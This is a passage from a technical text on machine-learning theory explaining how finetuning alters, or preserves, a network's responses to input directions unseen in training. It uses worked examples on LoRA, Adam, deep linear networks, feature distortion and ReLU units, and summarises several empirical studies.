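For the layer with weights (2, 1), the input (1, 1) and the label 5 give δ = −2. If the adapter has rank 1 and A₀ = (1, 0.5), then A₀x is 1.5, and with a learning rate of 0.1, B becomes 0.3. The weight change is (0.3, 0.15), which raises the response to the unseen direction (1, −1) from 1 to 1.15.

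Suppose instead that A₀ has 32 rows of independent, normally distributed entries. The response to a typical unit vector orthogonal to x then changes about 18% (1/√32) as much as the response to a unit vector along x. A wide layer has thousands of orthogonal directions, so most of the weight change lies along them. At a width of 4,096, only about 0.8% of the squared size of the first change lies along x.

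The damage is limited in another way. Later gradient steps add only multiples of the inputs to the rows of A, so for any unseen direction q, Aq always equals A₀q. Any q that is orthogonal to both the inputs and the rows of A₀ therefore keeps its old response. If the inputs span 1,000 of 4,096 dimensions, for example, LoRA with rank 32 still preserves the response in at least 3,064 of the 3,096 unseen dimensions. (With Adam, the changes to A can leave the span too.)

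In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) saw the effect of A₀ in a language model. They finetuned Qwen3-4B on mathematics with LoRA, using the same loss but two random seeds. The dot product between the strongest output directions of the two weight changes was 0.99, but between the strongest input directions it was only 0.07. The cosine between the whole weight changes was 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest, as we would expect if larger steps moved A further from its random start. Yet averaging the two adapters hardly raised the loss, so they seem to be two versions of the same solution. The input directions in a LoRA weight change thus depend on the random seed as well as the data.

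Choosing A from the data removes this randomness. *ZO-Act* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fixes A as the strongest directions of the finetuning inputs and trains only B. The weight change then stays in the span of those inputs even with Adam, because Adam rescales only the entries of B. With one input direction per matrix, Llama-3-8B scored 87.0% on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 92.0% after ordinary finetuning with Adam. Part of this gap probably comes from ZO-Act's noisier gradients, which it estimates from changes in the loss without a backward pass.

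### Do the inputs themselves stay put?

ZO-Act computes its input directions once, before training, so it relies on them remaining the strongest ones as the model changes. Dong and colleagues tested this in a separate run that trained all the weights of Llama-3-8B on RTE for three epochs. They compared the strongest input directions before and after training for the query matrices of an early, a middle and a late layer. The strongest direction hardly moved in any of the three layers, and the space spanned by the 32 strongest moved only slightly more.

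This fits with the much larger movements that Cheng and colleagues measured in image models, because individual hidden inputs can change a lot while the directions they share stay the same. But the null space of the inputs depends on their weakest directions, which the test on Llama did not measure. A small movement there could give the inputs a component along a direction where they had none, and that direction would no longer be in the null space.

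### The shape of real weight changes

Rounding adds another error to stored weights, unrelated to the inputs. Developers usually release models in bf16, a number format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Suppose a layer has weights of about (1, 0.01) and a gradient step adds (0.001, 0.001). In bf16, numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so rounding removes the change to the first weight but keeps most of the change to the second. The stored change is about (0, 0.001), which alters the layer's response to the input (1, −1) even though the original step did not.

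Altaf (2026) ran into this problem when measuring weight changes in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*. In runs that kept the weights in bf16 during training, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. Altaf repeated the runs with 32-bit weights.

Even then, the weight changes had full rank. A square matrix with full rank sends no vector to zero except the zero vector, so finetuning changed the layer's response to every input direction at least slightly. The sizes of these changes varied widely. In a small Qwen model finetuned on 10,000 instructions, the strongest direction held 4.2% of a matrix's energy (the sum of its squared entries) on average, compared with 0.6% for random matrices of the same shape. But 97% of the singular values were at least a hundredth of the largest. The weight change had a few strong directions and many weaker ones, and the weaker ones together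 held most of the energy.

If weight changes follow the inputs, the directions in which the inputs are strongest should receive a disproportionately large share of this energy. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) test this in *The Geometry of Learning* by comparing base models with versions finetuned to follow instructions or match human preferences. They make 14 such comparisons, using models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families.

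For each layer, they ran Wikipedia text through the base model and found the 50 directions in which the hidden inputs varied most. If Π projects onto these directions, the share of the weight change's energy that lies in them is

f = ‖ΔWΠ‖²/‖ΔW‖².

A randomly oriented change in a layer with d inputs would have, on average, a share 50/d of its energy in the 50 directions. Dividing the actual share, f, by 50/d gives the relative subspace fraction. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, the random share is 5%, so a change with 10% of its energy in those directions has a relative subspace fraction of 2.

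| Matrices | Side of ΔW measured | Average fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key | Input | 2.08 |
| Value and first MLP matrices | Input | 1.36 |
| Attention output and second MLP matrix | Output | 1.28 |

The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens each token attends to. Their fraction was above 1 in all 14 comparisons, ranging from 1.22 to 3.14. The fraction was higher when Ruscio and Thompson used text more like the finetuning data to define the 50 directions. For Llama-3-8B, it was 3.36 with Wikipedia text and 4.21 with conversations between users and assistants.

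Ruscio and Thompson measured the output matrices on the side that writes into the residual stream, the running vector that every block reads from and adds to. The exact result ties that side of ΔW to the backward signals, so the 1.28 does not show that output matrices follow their inputs less closely. The fairer comparison is with the value and first MLP matrices, which also read from the residual stream. Their lower fraction suggests that the inputs alone do not determine how the energy is distributed.

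A fraction of 2 is also a small effect in absolute terms. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, it means that the 50 strongest input directions hold 2.4% of the weight change's energy instead of the 1.2% expected by chance. As Ruscio and Thompson themselves point out, weight changes are enriched in the main input directions, but most of their energy lies outside them.

These results do not refute the claim that gradient descent keeps ΔW in the span of the inputs, because the 50 strongest directions are only a small part of that span, which may be the whole space. The measurement does test the graded prediction that the weights move most where the inputs are strongest. To judge that prediction, we need to know how much enrichment plain gradient descent would have produced.

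### How Adam weakens the link

Ruscio and Thompson trained Pythia-410M, a small language model, in three ways from the same starting point. The first continued ordinary training on Wikipedia text. The second used supervised finetuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers. The third used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour a preferred answer over a rejected one. Each run took 128 steps with Adam and no weight decay, and they repeated the experiment with three seeds.

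The table gives the average relative subspace fractions for the gradients and weight changes of the query and key matrices, measured at several points in training. The layers have 1,024 inputs, so a fraction of 1 corresponds to 4.9% of the energy.

| Quantity | Wikipedia text | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 10.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Raw gradient with inputs shuffled between tokens | 9.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
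| Adam's step | 5.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Total weight change so far | 6.7 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Sum of gradients so far | 10.8 | 7.4 | 7.6 |

On Wikipedia text, about 49% of the raw gradient's energy was in the 50 strongest directions, almost exactly the share of the inputs' variance in those directions. A sum of outer products should give this match if the backward signals are unrelated to the inputs. Shuffling supports this explanation, because pairing each backward signal with the wrong token's input hardly changed the fraction, so the concentration came from the inputs.

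Adam's step kept only 59% of this enrichment on Wikipedia text and 41% in the other two runs. The last row approximates what plain gradient descent would have accumulated, and it stays as concentrated as the raw gradient, so the loss of concentration came from Adam. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its usual size, which makes the steps larger for weights with small gradients and spreads the change over more directions.

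The shortfall is much larger in the released models. In six of them, Ruscio and Thompson found that the 50 strongest directions in one layer accounted for 43% to 61% of the inputs' variance but only 1.6% to 4.0% of the weight change's energy. They attribute this to the same effect of Adam over much longer training, though they did not track those models' runs.

Longer training could also explain some of it, even without Adam. Plain gradient descent finishes learning in the strong directions early and then continues in the weak ones, so the strong directions' share of the total change falls. The Pythia runs lasted 128 steps, which was too short to distinguish the two explanations.

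Another possible explanation is that the tokens' contributions cancel, especially along directions that all inputs share. Ruscio and Thompson tested this by dividing the size of the summed gradient by the sum of the sizes of the individual contributions. The result was between 0.06 and 0.09, so more than 90% of the total cancelled. Unrelated contributions would also cancel heavily, with 512 of equal size giving a ratio of about 0.04. The cancellation was about as strong inside the 50 main directions as outside them, so it made the gradient smaller without turning it away from the strongest inputs.

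The experiment has some weaknesses. The researchers used Wikipedia text both to define the 50 directions and to train one of the models, which may have raised that model's figures. In the DPO run, the model barely learned its task. Its preference for the better answer increased on only 46% to 55% of new examples.

### Six losses on the same data

SFT and DPO produced almost the same fractions in Pythia, but Nikolich and colleagues found that the two methods' weight changes can be nearly orthogonal. They trained Qwen3-4B with six losses on solutions to the same mathematics problems, using LoRA in the attention layers. SFT used all the solutions, and RFT used only the correct ones. RIFT weighted solutions by whether they were correct. DFT multiplied each token's loss by the probability the model gave that token. Offline GRPO weighted each solution by how its score compared with the average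 for that problem. DPO used pairs of correct and incorrect solutions.

The table compares the weight changes with those from SFT. It gives the average size of the dot product for the strongest directions, and the ranges also cover comparisons with RFT and RIFT.

| Loss | Cosine of whole change | Strongest output direction | Strongest input direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | 0.98 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
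| RIFT | 0.97 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Offline GRPO | about 0.74 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DFT | 0.57 | 0.64–0.67 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.66–0.70 |

These results are compatible with Ruscio and Thompson's, since weight changes can be orthogonal even when they use the same inputs. Multiplying the table's output and input figures, as in the earlier formula for rank-one changes, gives about 0.79 for offline GRPO, 0.61 for DFT and 0.07 for DPO, close to the cosines of the whole changes. DPO's change is nearly orthogonal to SFT's mainly because it writes to different output directions.

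The form of the DPO loss may explain this. Let a and b be the gradients that raise the probability of the correct and the incorrect solution. SFT trains on both solutions, so it moves the weights along a + b. DPO raises the probability of the correct solution and lowers that of the incorrect one, so at the start of training it moves the weights along a − b. The dot product of these two directions is ‖a‖² − ‖b‖², which is zero whenever a and b have the same length. Two losses can therefore give orthogonal weight changes even on the same text.

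The agreement between input directions is weaker evidence that the data determine those directions, because all six adapters started from the same random A₀. With different seeds, the agreement fell to 0.07 even for the same loss, so some or most of the 0.66–0.70 for DPO may come from the shared start. The Pythia runs are better evidence on this point because they trained the full matrices.

We also can't attribute DPO's low cosine entirely to its loss, because Nikolich and colleagues trained DPO with a learning rate ten times smaller than SFT's and about a fortieth as many examples. In SFT, changing the learning rate by a factor of ten reduced the cosine between the resulting weight changes to about 0.55. That is still far above DPO's 0.06, so the learning rate probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but they did not run DPO and SFT with matched settings.

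A small cosine is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Two random matrices with a million entries each typically have a cosine of about 0.001 in size, so the changes from DPO and SFT were much more similar than chance, despite being nearly orthogonal. *GRRR* (2026) raises the same issue in a study of models that go through SFT and then reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers. The change from reinforcement learning was nearly orthogonal to the change from SFT, or pointed slightly against it. When the two methods trained separate models instead, their changes were substantially more aligned. When SFT came first, it may have already made the changes that both methods would make, leaving reinforcement learning to make different ones.

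## Why deep networks can change on preserved directions

The identity ΔW P⊥ = 0 holds for one weight matrix at a time. In a deep network, the output of that matrix passes through later layers, which finetuning also changes. The first layer's output for an unseen direction can therefore stay exactly as it was after pretraining while the network's final output changes.

Even a network of two linear layers with a single number between them can change its output on a preserved direction. The first layer computes h = b·x and the second multiplies h by a weight v, so together they act like one layer with weights vb. Suppose pretraining left b at about (1.34, 0.67) and v at about 1.50. The combined weights are then (2, 1), as in the earlier examples. We finetune both layers on the input (1, 1) with the label 5, using very small gradient steps. Every change to b is a multiple of (1, 1), so b·(1,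 −1) stays at 0.67. But finetuning also raises v to 1.91, because a larger v moves the output toward 5. The network's response to (1, −1) is v times b·(1, −1), so it rises from 1 to 1.28.

The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but the first layer maps both onto the same line, so (1, −1) gives the second layer no new direction.

### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network is a chain of weight matrices with no nonlinear functions between them. If it has one output, it computes β·x for some vector β, as a single layer would. Training moves β differently, though, because each step changes several matrices whose product is β.

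Shachaf and colleagues work out where finetuning ends in such a network. Their Theorem 5.2 keeps the assumptions of their one-layer theorem (independent inputs, perfect pretraining and zero final loss) and gives, for L layers,

β = (‖β‖/‖θ_S‖)^((L−1)/L) P⊥θ_S + P∥θ_T.

θ_S holds the pretrained weights and θ_T the correct weights for the new task. With L = 1, the exponent is zero, so the formula reduces to the one-layer result. With more layers, finetuning multiplies the pretrained response to every unseen direction by the same factor, which depends on how much the whole network's weights have grown or shrunk.

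The theorem also assumes that the network was balanced before pretraining. In a balanced network, each pair of neighbouring matrices satisfies W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} = W_jW_jᵀ. In the two-layer example, this means v² equals the squared length of b, and both are about 2.24. Weights that start very close to zero are approximately balanced, and infinitely small gradient steps preserve balance exactly during both pretraining and finetuning.

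The proof has three steps:

1. The last matrix has a single row, so its rank is one. Balance passes this property down the chain, so every matrix has rank one and they all have the same singular value, s. The length of β is therefore s^L. After pretraining, the first layer does nothing except take the dot product of its input with θ_S, up to scale, and write the result along one hidden direction.
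2. The gradient for the first layer is built from the inputs, so the part of that layer that acts on unseen directions never changes.
3. The remaining L − 1 layers multiply whatever the first layer writes by s^(L−1), which equals ‖β‖^((L−1)/L). Dividing this by its value before finetuning gives the factor in the theorem.

Since ‖β‖ appears on both sides of the formula, we have to solve for it. The table gives the solution for pretrained weights (2, 1), input (1, 1) and label 5.

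| Layers | Finetuned weights β | Response to (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | 1 |
| 2 | (3.14, 1.86) | 1.28 |
| 3 | (3.20, 1.80) | 1.39 |
| 5 | (3.25, 1.75) | 1.49 |
| Infinitely many | (3.33, 1.67) | 1.67 |

All five networks give the correct answer for (1, 1). For infinitely many layers, the exponent becomes 1 and the formula simplifies to

β = (‖P∥θ_T‖/‖P∥θ_S‖) P⊥θ_S + P∥θ_T.

The ratio compares the weights within the span after finetuning with those before. Here the response to (1, 1) grows from 3 to 5, so the ratio is 5/3. The response to (1, −1) therefore also grows, from 1 to 5/3.

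Labels don't affect the response to unseen directions in a single layer, but they do in a deep network. Finetuning on a label of 1.5 instead of 5 would halve the response to (1, 1), and in the infinite limit it would also halve the response to (1, −1). The label's sign doesn't affect the response to (1, −1), because the factor depends only on lengths. A label of −5 would still give +5/3.

This damage is mild compared with what full finetuning could do. If the pretrained response to an unseen direction was zero, it stays zero, and if one unseen direction had twice the response of another, that remains true.

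### When rescaling helps

Rescaling the responses to unseen directions is useful if the new task is the old one in different units. For example, we might finetune a model that predicts heights in metres to predict them in feet. The correct new weights are a multiple of the old ones, θ_T = αθ_S. Shachaf and colleagues prove that an infinitely deep linear network learns this task perfectly, even from one example. A single-layer network corrects only the directions in its finetuning data, so its predictions along other directions stay in metres.

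Depth also changes their error bound for inputs that vary equally in every direction, which was about (d − n)/d times ‖θ_T − θ_S‖² for a single layer. For the infinitely deep network, the squared distance gives way to

‖θ_T‖² ‖θ_T/‖θ_T‖ − θ_S/‖θ_S‖‖²,

plus a small term. This depends on the angle between the two tasks and the size of the new one, but not on the size of the old one.

Simulations with ordinary depths gave consistent results. The researchers made the target a scaled copy of the source plus noise about half as long as the source, and finetuned on one example for every ten dimensions. Depth made no difference when the scale was about 1, but improved accuracy more as the scale grew. In a seven-layer network, enlarging the target weights hurt much more than enlarging the source weights.

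Depth can also increase the error. If the correct weights in the table's example were (2, 3), the correct response to (1, −1) would be −1. A single layer would be off by 2, and the infinitely deep network by 2.67.

### Freezing the first layers

The trouble comes from later layers changing, but training only some of the layers can make the new task almost impossible to learn. Developers often freeze the first layers of a network during finetuning, usually to avoid overfitting them to a small dataset. Shachaf and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.5 that if we do this in a balanced deep linear network, the finetuned model is cθ_S for some number c, however much data we use.

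The two-layer example shows why. If we freeze b, the second layer receives only b·x and can only rescale it. After pretraining, the response to (1, 1) was three times the response to (1, −1), so finetuning cannot change that ratio. It can fit the label 5 for (1, 1), but it cannot also fit the label 4 for (1, −1). A wider hidden layer would not help in a balanced network, because the first matrix would still have rank one and the hidden units would all be multiples of a single number computed from the input.

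The result depends on how large the weights were when pretraining began. If they were close to zero, pretraining builds a first layer that contains only the old task. If they were larger, the first layer also keeps much of its random initial matrix, which passes other information about the input to the layers above. Shachaf and colleagues therefore suggest using larger initial weights or pretraining on several tasks at once as workarounds.

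In their experiment, the initial weights were small but not exactly balanced, so the frozen layer could in principle pass on more than one number. The frozen model still failed to improve with more data, while ordinary finetuning needed fewer examples than training from scratch. The researchers think the extra information in the frozen layer was so faint that gradient descent would have taken too long to use it.

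### How the starting weights affect unseen directions

The size of the initial weights also matters in other architectures, even if every layer trains. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* studies diagonal linear networks, in which each input entry has its own first-layer and second-layer weights and never mixes with other entries before the final sum. The researchers keep the first-layer weights from pretraining but reset the network's output to zero before finetuning, so pretraining can influence the result only through the features it built.

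They prove that finetuning selects the weights with the smallest total penalty among all those that fit the data. The penalty is lower for entries that had large weights after pretraining, and how much lower depends on c, a measure of the squared size of the weights before pretraining. For the single input (1, 1), with the new second-layer weights starting at zero, their formula makes each finetuned weight proportional to

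1 + √(1 + (βᵢ/c)²),

where βᵢ is the pretrained weight for that entry.

With pretrained weights (2, 1) and the label 5, the response to (1, −1) ends at 1.55 if c is 0.1, at 0.73 if c is 1, and at 0.02 if c is 10. The pretrained function and the finetuning data are the same in all three cases. Finetuning reuses the pretrained features when c is small and makes almost no use of them when c is large.

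The balance between layers also matters. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layer let the network both reuse and refine its features, which helps if the new task needs only some of the old features. The researchers found that the same two properties of the initial weights affected accuracy after finetuning in image classifiers and in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic.

*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) studies finetuning that starts from the pretrained function instead of from zero. In the limiting case it analyses, pretraining mainly affects the result through which entries had nonzero weights and the signs of those weights, and their sizes don't matter. So there is no general formula for what depth does to an unseen direction. We would need to know the architecture and how its developers initialised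 it, and the initialisation is hard to find out for most released models.

### A new output layer on pretrained features

Except for the reset network, every network in the examples so far was fully pretrained. But developers who adapt an image model to new categories usually replace its output layer, or head, with one that starts from random or zero weights. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens to unseen directions in this situation.

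Their model has a pretrained matrix B, which turns an input into a few features, and a new head v, which combines the features into one output, v·Bx. The gradient for B is built from the training inputs, so finetuning doesn't change the features of any input orthogonal to them. It does change the features of the training inputs, and the researchers call this uneven change feature distortion. The head is trained on the altered features but is also applied to the unaltered ones.

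Suppose there is one feature, with weights (0.8, 0.6), and the correct output is always 5 times the feature. The correct outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) are then 4 and 3. We finetune on the input (1, 0) with the label 4, starting the head at 0.

If we train only the head, it has to reach 5 to fit the label, and the network's output for (0, 1) is then correct too. If we train both layers, the feature's response to (1, 0) grows from 0.8 to 2.08, so the head only has to reach 1.92 for their product to be 4. The feature's response to (0, 1) is preserved at 0.6, but the head now multiplies it by 1.92, so the network outputs 1.15 instead of 3.

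Kumar and colleagues prove that some error of this kind is unavoidable when the head starts in the wrong place. Let w* be the correct overall weights, k the number of features and ε the error in the pretrained features. Let φ measure how far the head starts from the correct one, v*, through φ² = |(v₀·v*)² − (v*·v*)²|. At every moment of finetuning, the root-mean-square error on new inputs is at least

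√σ × [(cos θ/√k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖)/(1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε].

Here σ is the smallest average squared component of the new inputs in any direction, and θ is the largest principal angle between the subspace that the features use and the unseen directions. The bound assumes that the new inputs have a component in every direction and that the training inputs leave enough directions unseen.

The proof shows that the model makes errors no matter when training stops. If the head is still far from v*, the model gives wrong answers in the unseen directions, where the features haven't moved. If the head has come close to v*, it has moved a long way, and the features of the training inputs must have too, because very small gradient steps keep the difference between the squared sizes of the head and the feature matrix constant. The model then gives wrong answers on the training inputs because the head is correct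 but their features have changed.

In the example, when new inputs vary equally in both directions, the bound is about 0.42 and the actual error at the end of finetuning is 1.85. So the theorem establishes that the error exists, but the bound is a poor estimate of its size.

### Experiments on shifted images

Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction on real image classifiers, mostly ResNet-50, a 50-layer network. They finetuned each model on one set of images, then tested it both on similar images and on images of the same categories from a different source. For example, a model finetuned to recognise bears from photographs of black bears and sloth bears had to recognise brown bears and polar bears. Another, finetuned on sketches, had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings.

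They compared full finetuning, training only the head (linear probing), and training the head first and then everything. The table gives accuracy in percent. The averages cover six sets of similar images and ten sets of shifted ones.

| Test images | Full finetuning | Head only | Head first, then everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar, average | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Shifted, average | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
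| Other kinds of animal | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Sketches to other styles | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Satellite images from other continents | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Near-copy of the training distribution | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

Training only the head did better on eight of the ten shifts. The two exceptions were datasets that other researchers had built to resemble the training data closely, as in the last row. But three shifts, including the one from sketches, account for almost nine tenths of the average difference between the first two methods.

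Overfitting does not explain the gap. The researchers also chose the learning rate and stopping point that worked best on the shifted images, which nobody could do in practice, and full finetuning still averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for training the head alone. The gap seems to require good pretrained features. When they switched to a weaker pretrained model for the animal task, full finetuning was more accurate on the shifted images, with 71% against 66%.

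These results agree with the theory, but they don't show that orthogonality is the cause. The most relevant evidence for that is how far the features moved. In the animal task, full finetuning moved the features of similar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference has the predicted sign, but in the theory the features of unseen inputs should not move at all. The features of shifted images moved 89% as far as those of similar ones, so pictures of polar bears are evidently not orthogonal to pictures of black bears.

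Results from CLIP, a different kind of model that relates images to text, count more strongly against this part of the theory. *Lipsum-FT* (2024) finetuned three sizes of CLIP, measured the same distances, and found no notable difference on average between the two groups of images. On the dataset of sketches and other styles, the features of the shifted images moved further than those of the other group. Training the head first reduced the movement for both groups. So the remedy seems to work in CLIP, but the uneven movement that was supposed to explain the problem did not appear.

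### Why training the head first helps

In the two-dimensional example, training the head first brings it to 5, where the loss is zero, so full finetuning then changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the pretrained features are perfect. They acknowledge that the proof is only a first step, since with perfect features we could stop after training the head, and they could not prove an upper limit on the error for imperfect features. In the animal task, training the head first reduced the average movement of the features to 0.0011 on similar images and 0.0009 on shifted ones, about a twentieth of what full finetuning alone produced.

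Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, found a second reason for this reduction. They finetuned RoBERTa, an older language model, on 13 text-classification datasets. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, training the head alone increased its size from 0.78 to 31. The head grew this much because cross-entropy loss keeps falling as correct predictions become more confident, and only the head could change to increase that confidence.

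The larger the head, the less the features need to change. To raise the output by 3, a feature must rise by 3 if the head multiplies it by 1, but only by 0.1 if the head multiplies it by 30. When Tomihari and Sato rescaled the head before full finetuning, larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes. With LoRA on RTE, training the head first reduced the average feature change from 10.6 to 4.6.

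The analysis treats the network's output as a nearly linear function of its weights and covers only one pass through the data, so it leaves out much of what happens in a long training run.

Large heads can also make a classifier overconfident. On RTE, the largest gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy was 64 percentage points when the head was trained first, compared with 53 for ordinary finetuning. A simple correction after training, dividing all the scores by a suitable constant, reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points respectively.

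Researchers agree less about how long the protection lasts. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) argues that training the head first only delays the distortion. In its experiments, the features eventually moved about as far as in full finetuning, and test accuracy suffered. The paper recommends using a smaller learning rate for the inner layers throughout training. In the two-dimensional example, where the correct response to (0, 1) is 3, a learning rate for the feature one-tenth as large as the head's would bring the response to 1.88, and one a hundredth as large would bring it to 2.63. But on the animal task, Kumar and colleagues found that a higher learning rate for the head did not work as well as training the head first.

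Most finetuning of language models keeps the model's existing output layer, which scores every token in its vocabulary, instead of adding a new head. If that layer is already nearly right for the new task, φ is close to zero and the bound of Kumar and colleagues doesn't imply any error. Training the head first should then help less, at least for the reasons they give.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) provides some evidence for this. The experiment applied reinforcement learning to Pythia-2.8B, a language model that had already gone through supervised finetuning. Training the output layer first made the reward rise faster once full training began. But the features moved as far as they did without this step, and the size of the output layer hardly changed, so neither explains the faster rise. The method made its largest changes to the scores of tokens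 that mark structure, such as the end of a text or an appendix heading, while ordinary reinforcement learning mostly changed the scores of content words.

The output layer of such a model can still change responses to text unlike the finetuning data. In Pythia-2.8B, the feature vectors of different samples had an average cosine similarity of 0.61, and the lowest for any pair was about 0.25, so a change learned from one sample affects the scores for all the others.

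### Hidden inputs that drift

For a layer in the middle of a network, there is a further problem. The result for a single layer compares its responses to the same hidden input before and after finetuning. But finetuning also changes the earlier layers, so the same text may produce a different hidden input afterwards. If the hidden input moves from h to h + Δh, the layer's new output is

(W + ΔW)(h + Δh) = Wh + WΔh + ΔWh + ΔWΔh.

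If h was an unseen direction for this layer, ΔWh is zero, but the other two new terms can be nonzero. WΔh is the pretrained layer's response to the drift, so it appears even if we freeze this layer. ΔWΔh appears when the drift has a component along the finetuning inputs.

Suppose W is (2, 1), ΔW is (1, 1) and h is (1, −1). The old output is 1, and the new output is also 1 if h doesn't change. If earlier layers change h to (1.2, −0.9), the new output is 1.8. The pretrained weights contribute 0.5 of the 0.8 increase, and the weight change contributes 0.3.

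Drift therefore has two effects. As we saw for a single layer, drift in the hidden inputs of the training examples can enlarge the span that contains ΔW. Drift in the hidden input of a test example changes the output even if that span stays the same. The study of WUDI-Merging measured how the hidden inputs of training examples moved in image models, but this measurement can't rule out the second effect, because a test example may overlap with the training data in an earlier layer and not in this one.

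### Units that switch on and off

The nonlinear functions between layers create one more way for responses to change. The simplest of these functions is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each output of the weight matrix passes through its own ReLU, and we call the two together a unit. A unit first computes z = w·x. We call it open for an input if z is positive, in which case it outputs z, and closed otherwise, in which case it outputs 0.

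If x is orthogonal to all the finetuning inputs and does not drift, z and the unit's output stay the same. But most inputs mix seen and unseen components, and the ReLU prevents us from treating these separately. Take a unit with weights (2, 1). Adding the unseen component (1, −1) to the input (1, 1) raises its output from 3 to 4. Now suppose finetuning moves the weights to (−3, −4), as the label −7 did in the linear example. The unit's z for (1, −1) is still 1. But z is now −7 for (1, 1) and −6 for the sum, so the unit outputs 0 in both cases, and adding the unseen component no longer changes the output.

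Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting*, give an exact formula for the total change in a unit's output. Write z for its value before finetuning and ẑ for its value afterwards, and add up the squared changes in output over any set of tokens:

Total = Σ(ẑ − z)² over tokens where the unit stays open
 + Σz² over tokens where it closes
 + Σẑ² over tokens where it opens.

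The proof is by cases. If the unit is open before and after the weight change, its output goes from z to ẑ. If it closes, its output falls from z to 0, and if it opens, its output rises from 0 to ẑ. If it stays closed for a token, that token contributes nothing, however much z has changed. The formula is exact and holds for any weight change, whichever optimizer produced it.

In an example that illustrates all three terms, finetuning moves the unit's weights from (2, 1) to (3, 2) while the hidden inputs of three tokens stay fixed.

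| Hidden input | z before | z after | Output before | Output after | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| (4, −7) | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−4, 7) | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The unit stays active for the first token, becomes inactive for the second and becomes active for the third. The total squared change in its output is 6. Without the ReLU, it would have been 1 + 9 + 9 = 19, so here the ReLU keeps much of the weight change from showing in the output.

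Closed units also restrict learning. When a unit is closed for a token, a small change in z does not affect the output, so the unit's backward signal is zero and the token adds nothing to its gradient. Each row of a gradient step therefore lies in the span of the tokens for which that row's unit is open. This restriction is stronger than the one for a linear layer, where all the rows share the span of all the inputs.

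The difference can be very large. Zhang and colleagues ran 2,048 tokens through OPT-1.3b, a language model that uses ReLUs and whose layers are 2,048 numbers wide. Across all pairs of a token and a unit, 96% were closed. The median unit was open for only 11 tokens, and 19.5% of units were open for none. For at least half of the units, then, the gradient from all these tokens spans at most 11 directions out of about two thousand. (They use this to build a separate projection for each unit.)

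That figure describes one gradient step at the pretrained weights. As training goes on, units open for new tokens, which then contribute to the gradient. A unit opens for a token only if z rises by more than its distance below zero. For (−4, 7), that distance was 1 and z rose by 3. In a short run with small steps, only tokens already close to the threshold can switch. But the earlier layers can also push a token across it by changing its hidden input. The formula allows for this if we compute ẑ from the new hidden input. Zhang and colleagues state their guarantees for fixed hidden inputs, and note that their measurements on the whole model also include drift.

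Estimates based on gradients at the pretrained weights miss the units that open. For the token (−4, 7), the gradient of the unit's output is zero, so such an estimate predicts no change, but the output rises by 2. Zhang and colleagues saw the effect of this omission in a related problem, repairing a model after deleting some of its weights. They chose new values for the remaining weights by minimising an estimate of the output error that counted only the open pairs. On OPT-1.3b, solving that minimisation exactly left the model's loss 1.94 higher than no repair.

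## Overlap of gradients in a whole network

A linear layer keeps its pretrained response to any input that is orthogonal to every input it received in finetuning. A similar rule holds for a whole network, with the gradients of its outputs with respect to its weights in place of the inputs. This rule is approximate because it assumes that the outputs depend almost linearly on the weights throughout finetuning.

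Collect all the trainable numbers in the network into one long vector θ, and let f(x) be a single output, such as the score of one token. The gradient g(x) gives the rate at which f(x) would rise with each of those numbers, measured at their pretrained values. For a small change Δ in the parameters,

new f(x) ≈ f(x) + g(x)·Δ.

This linearised model is linear in its parameters, though it can still be a very nonlinear function of the text x.

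By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on a finetuning example xₜ is eₜg(xₜ), where eₜ is the rate at which the loss rises with the output. If g keeps its pretrained values during training, the gradient steps add up to

Δ = −Σₜ ηₜeₜg(xₜ),

and the output on another input q changes by

−Σₜ ηₜeₜ g(xₜ)·g(q).

The total change in the weights lies in the tangent space, the span of the gradients of the model's outputs on the finetuning examples. If g(q), the gradient of the output f(q), is orthogonal to that space, finetuning does not change f(q). A model with k outputs has k gradients for each example, so m examples give a tangent space of at most mk dimensions.

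### The kernel as a sum over layers

Researchers call the dot product g(x)·g(q) the neural tangent kernel, K(x, q). When it is positive, a step that raises the output on x also raises the output on q.

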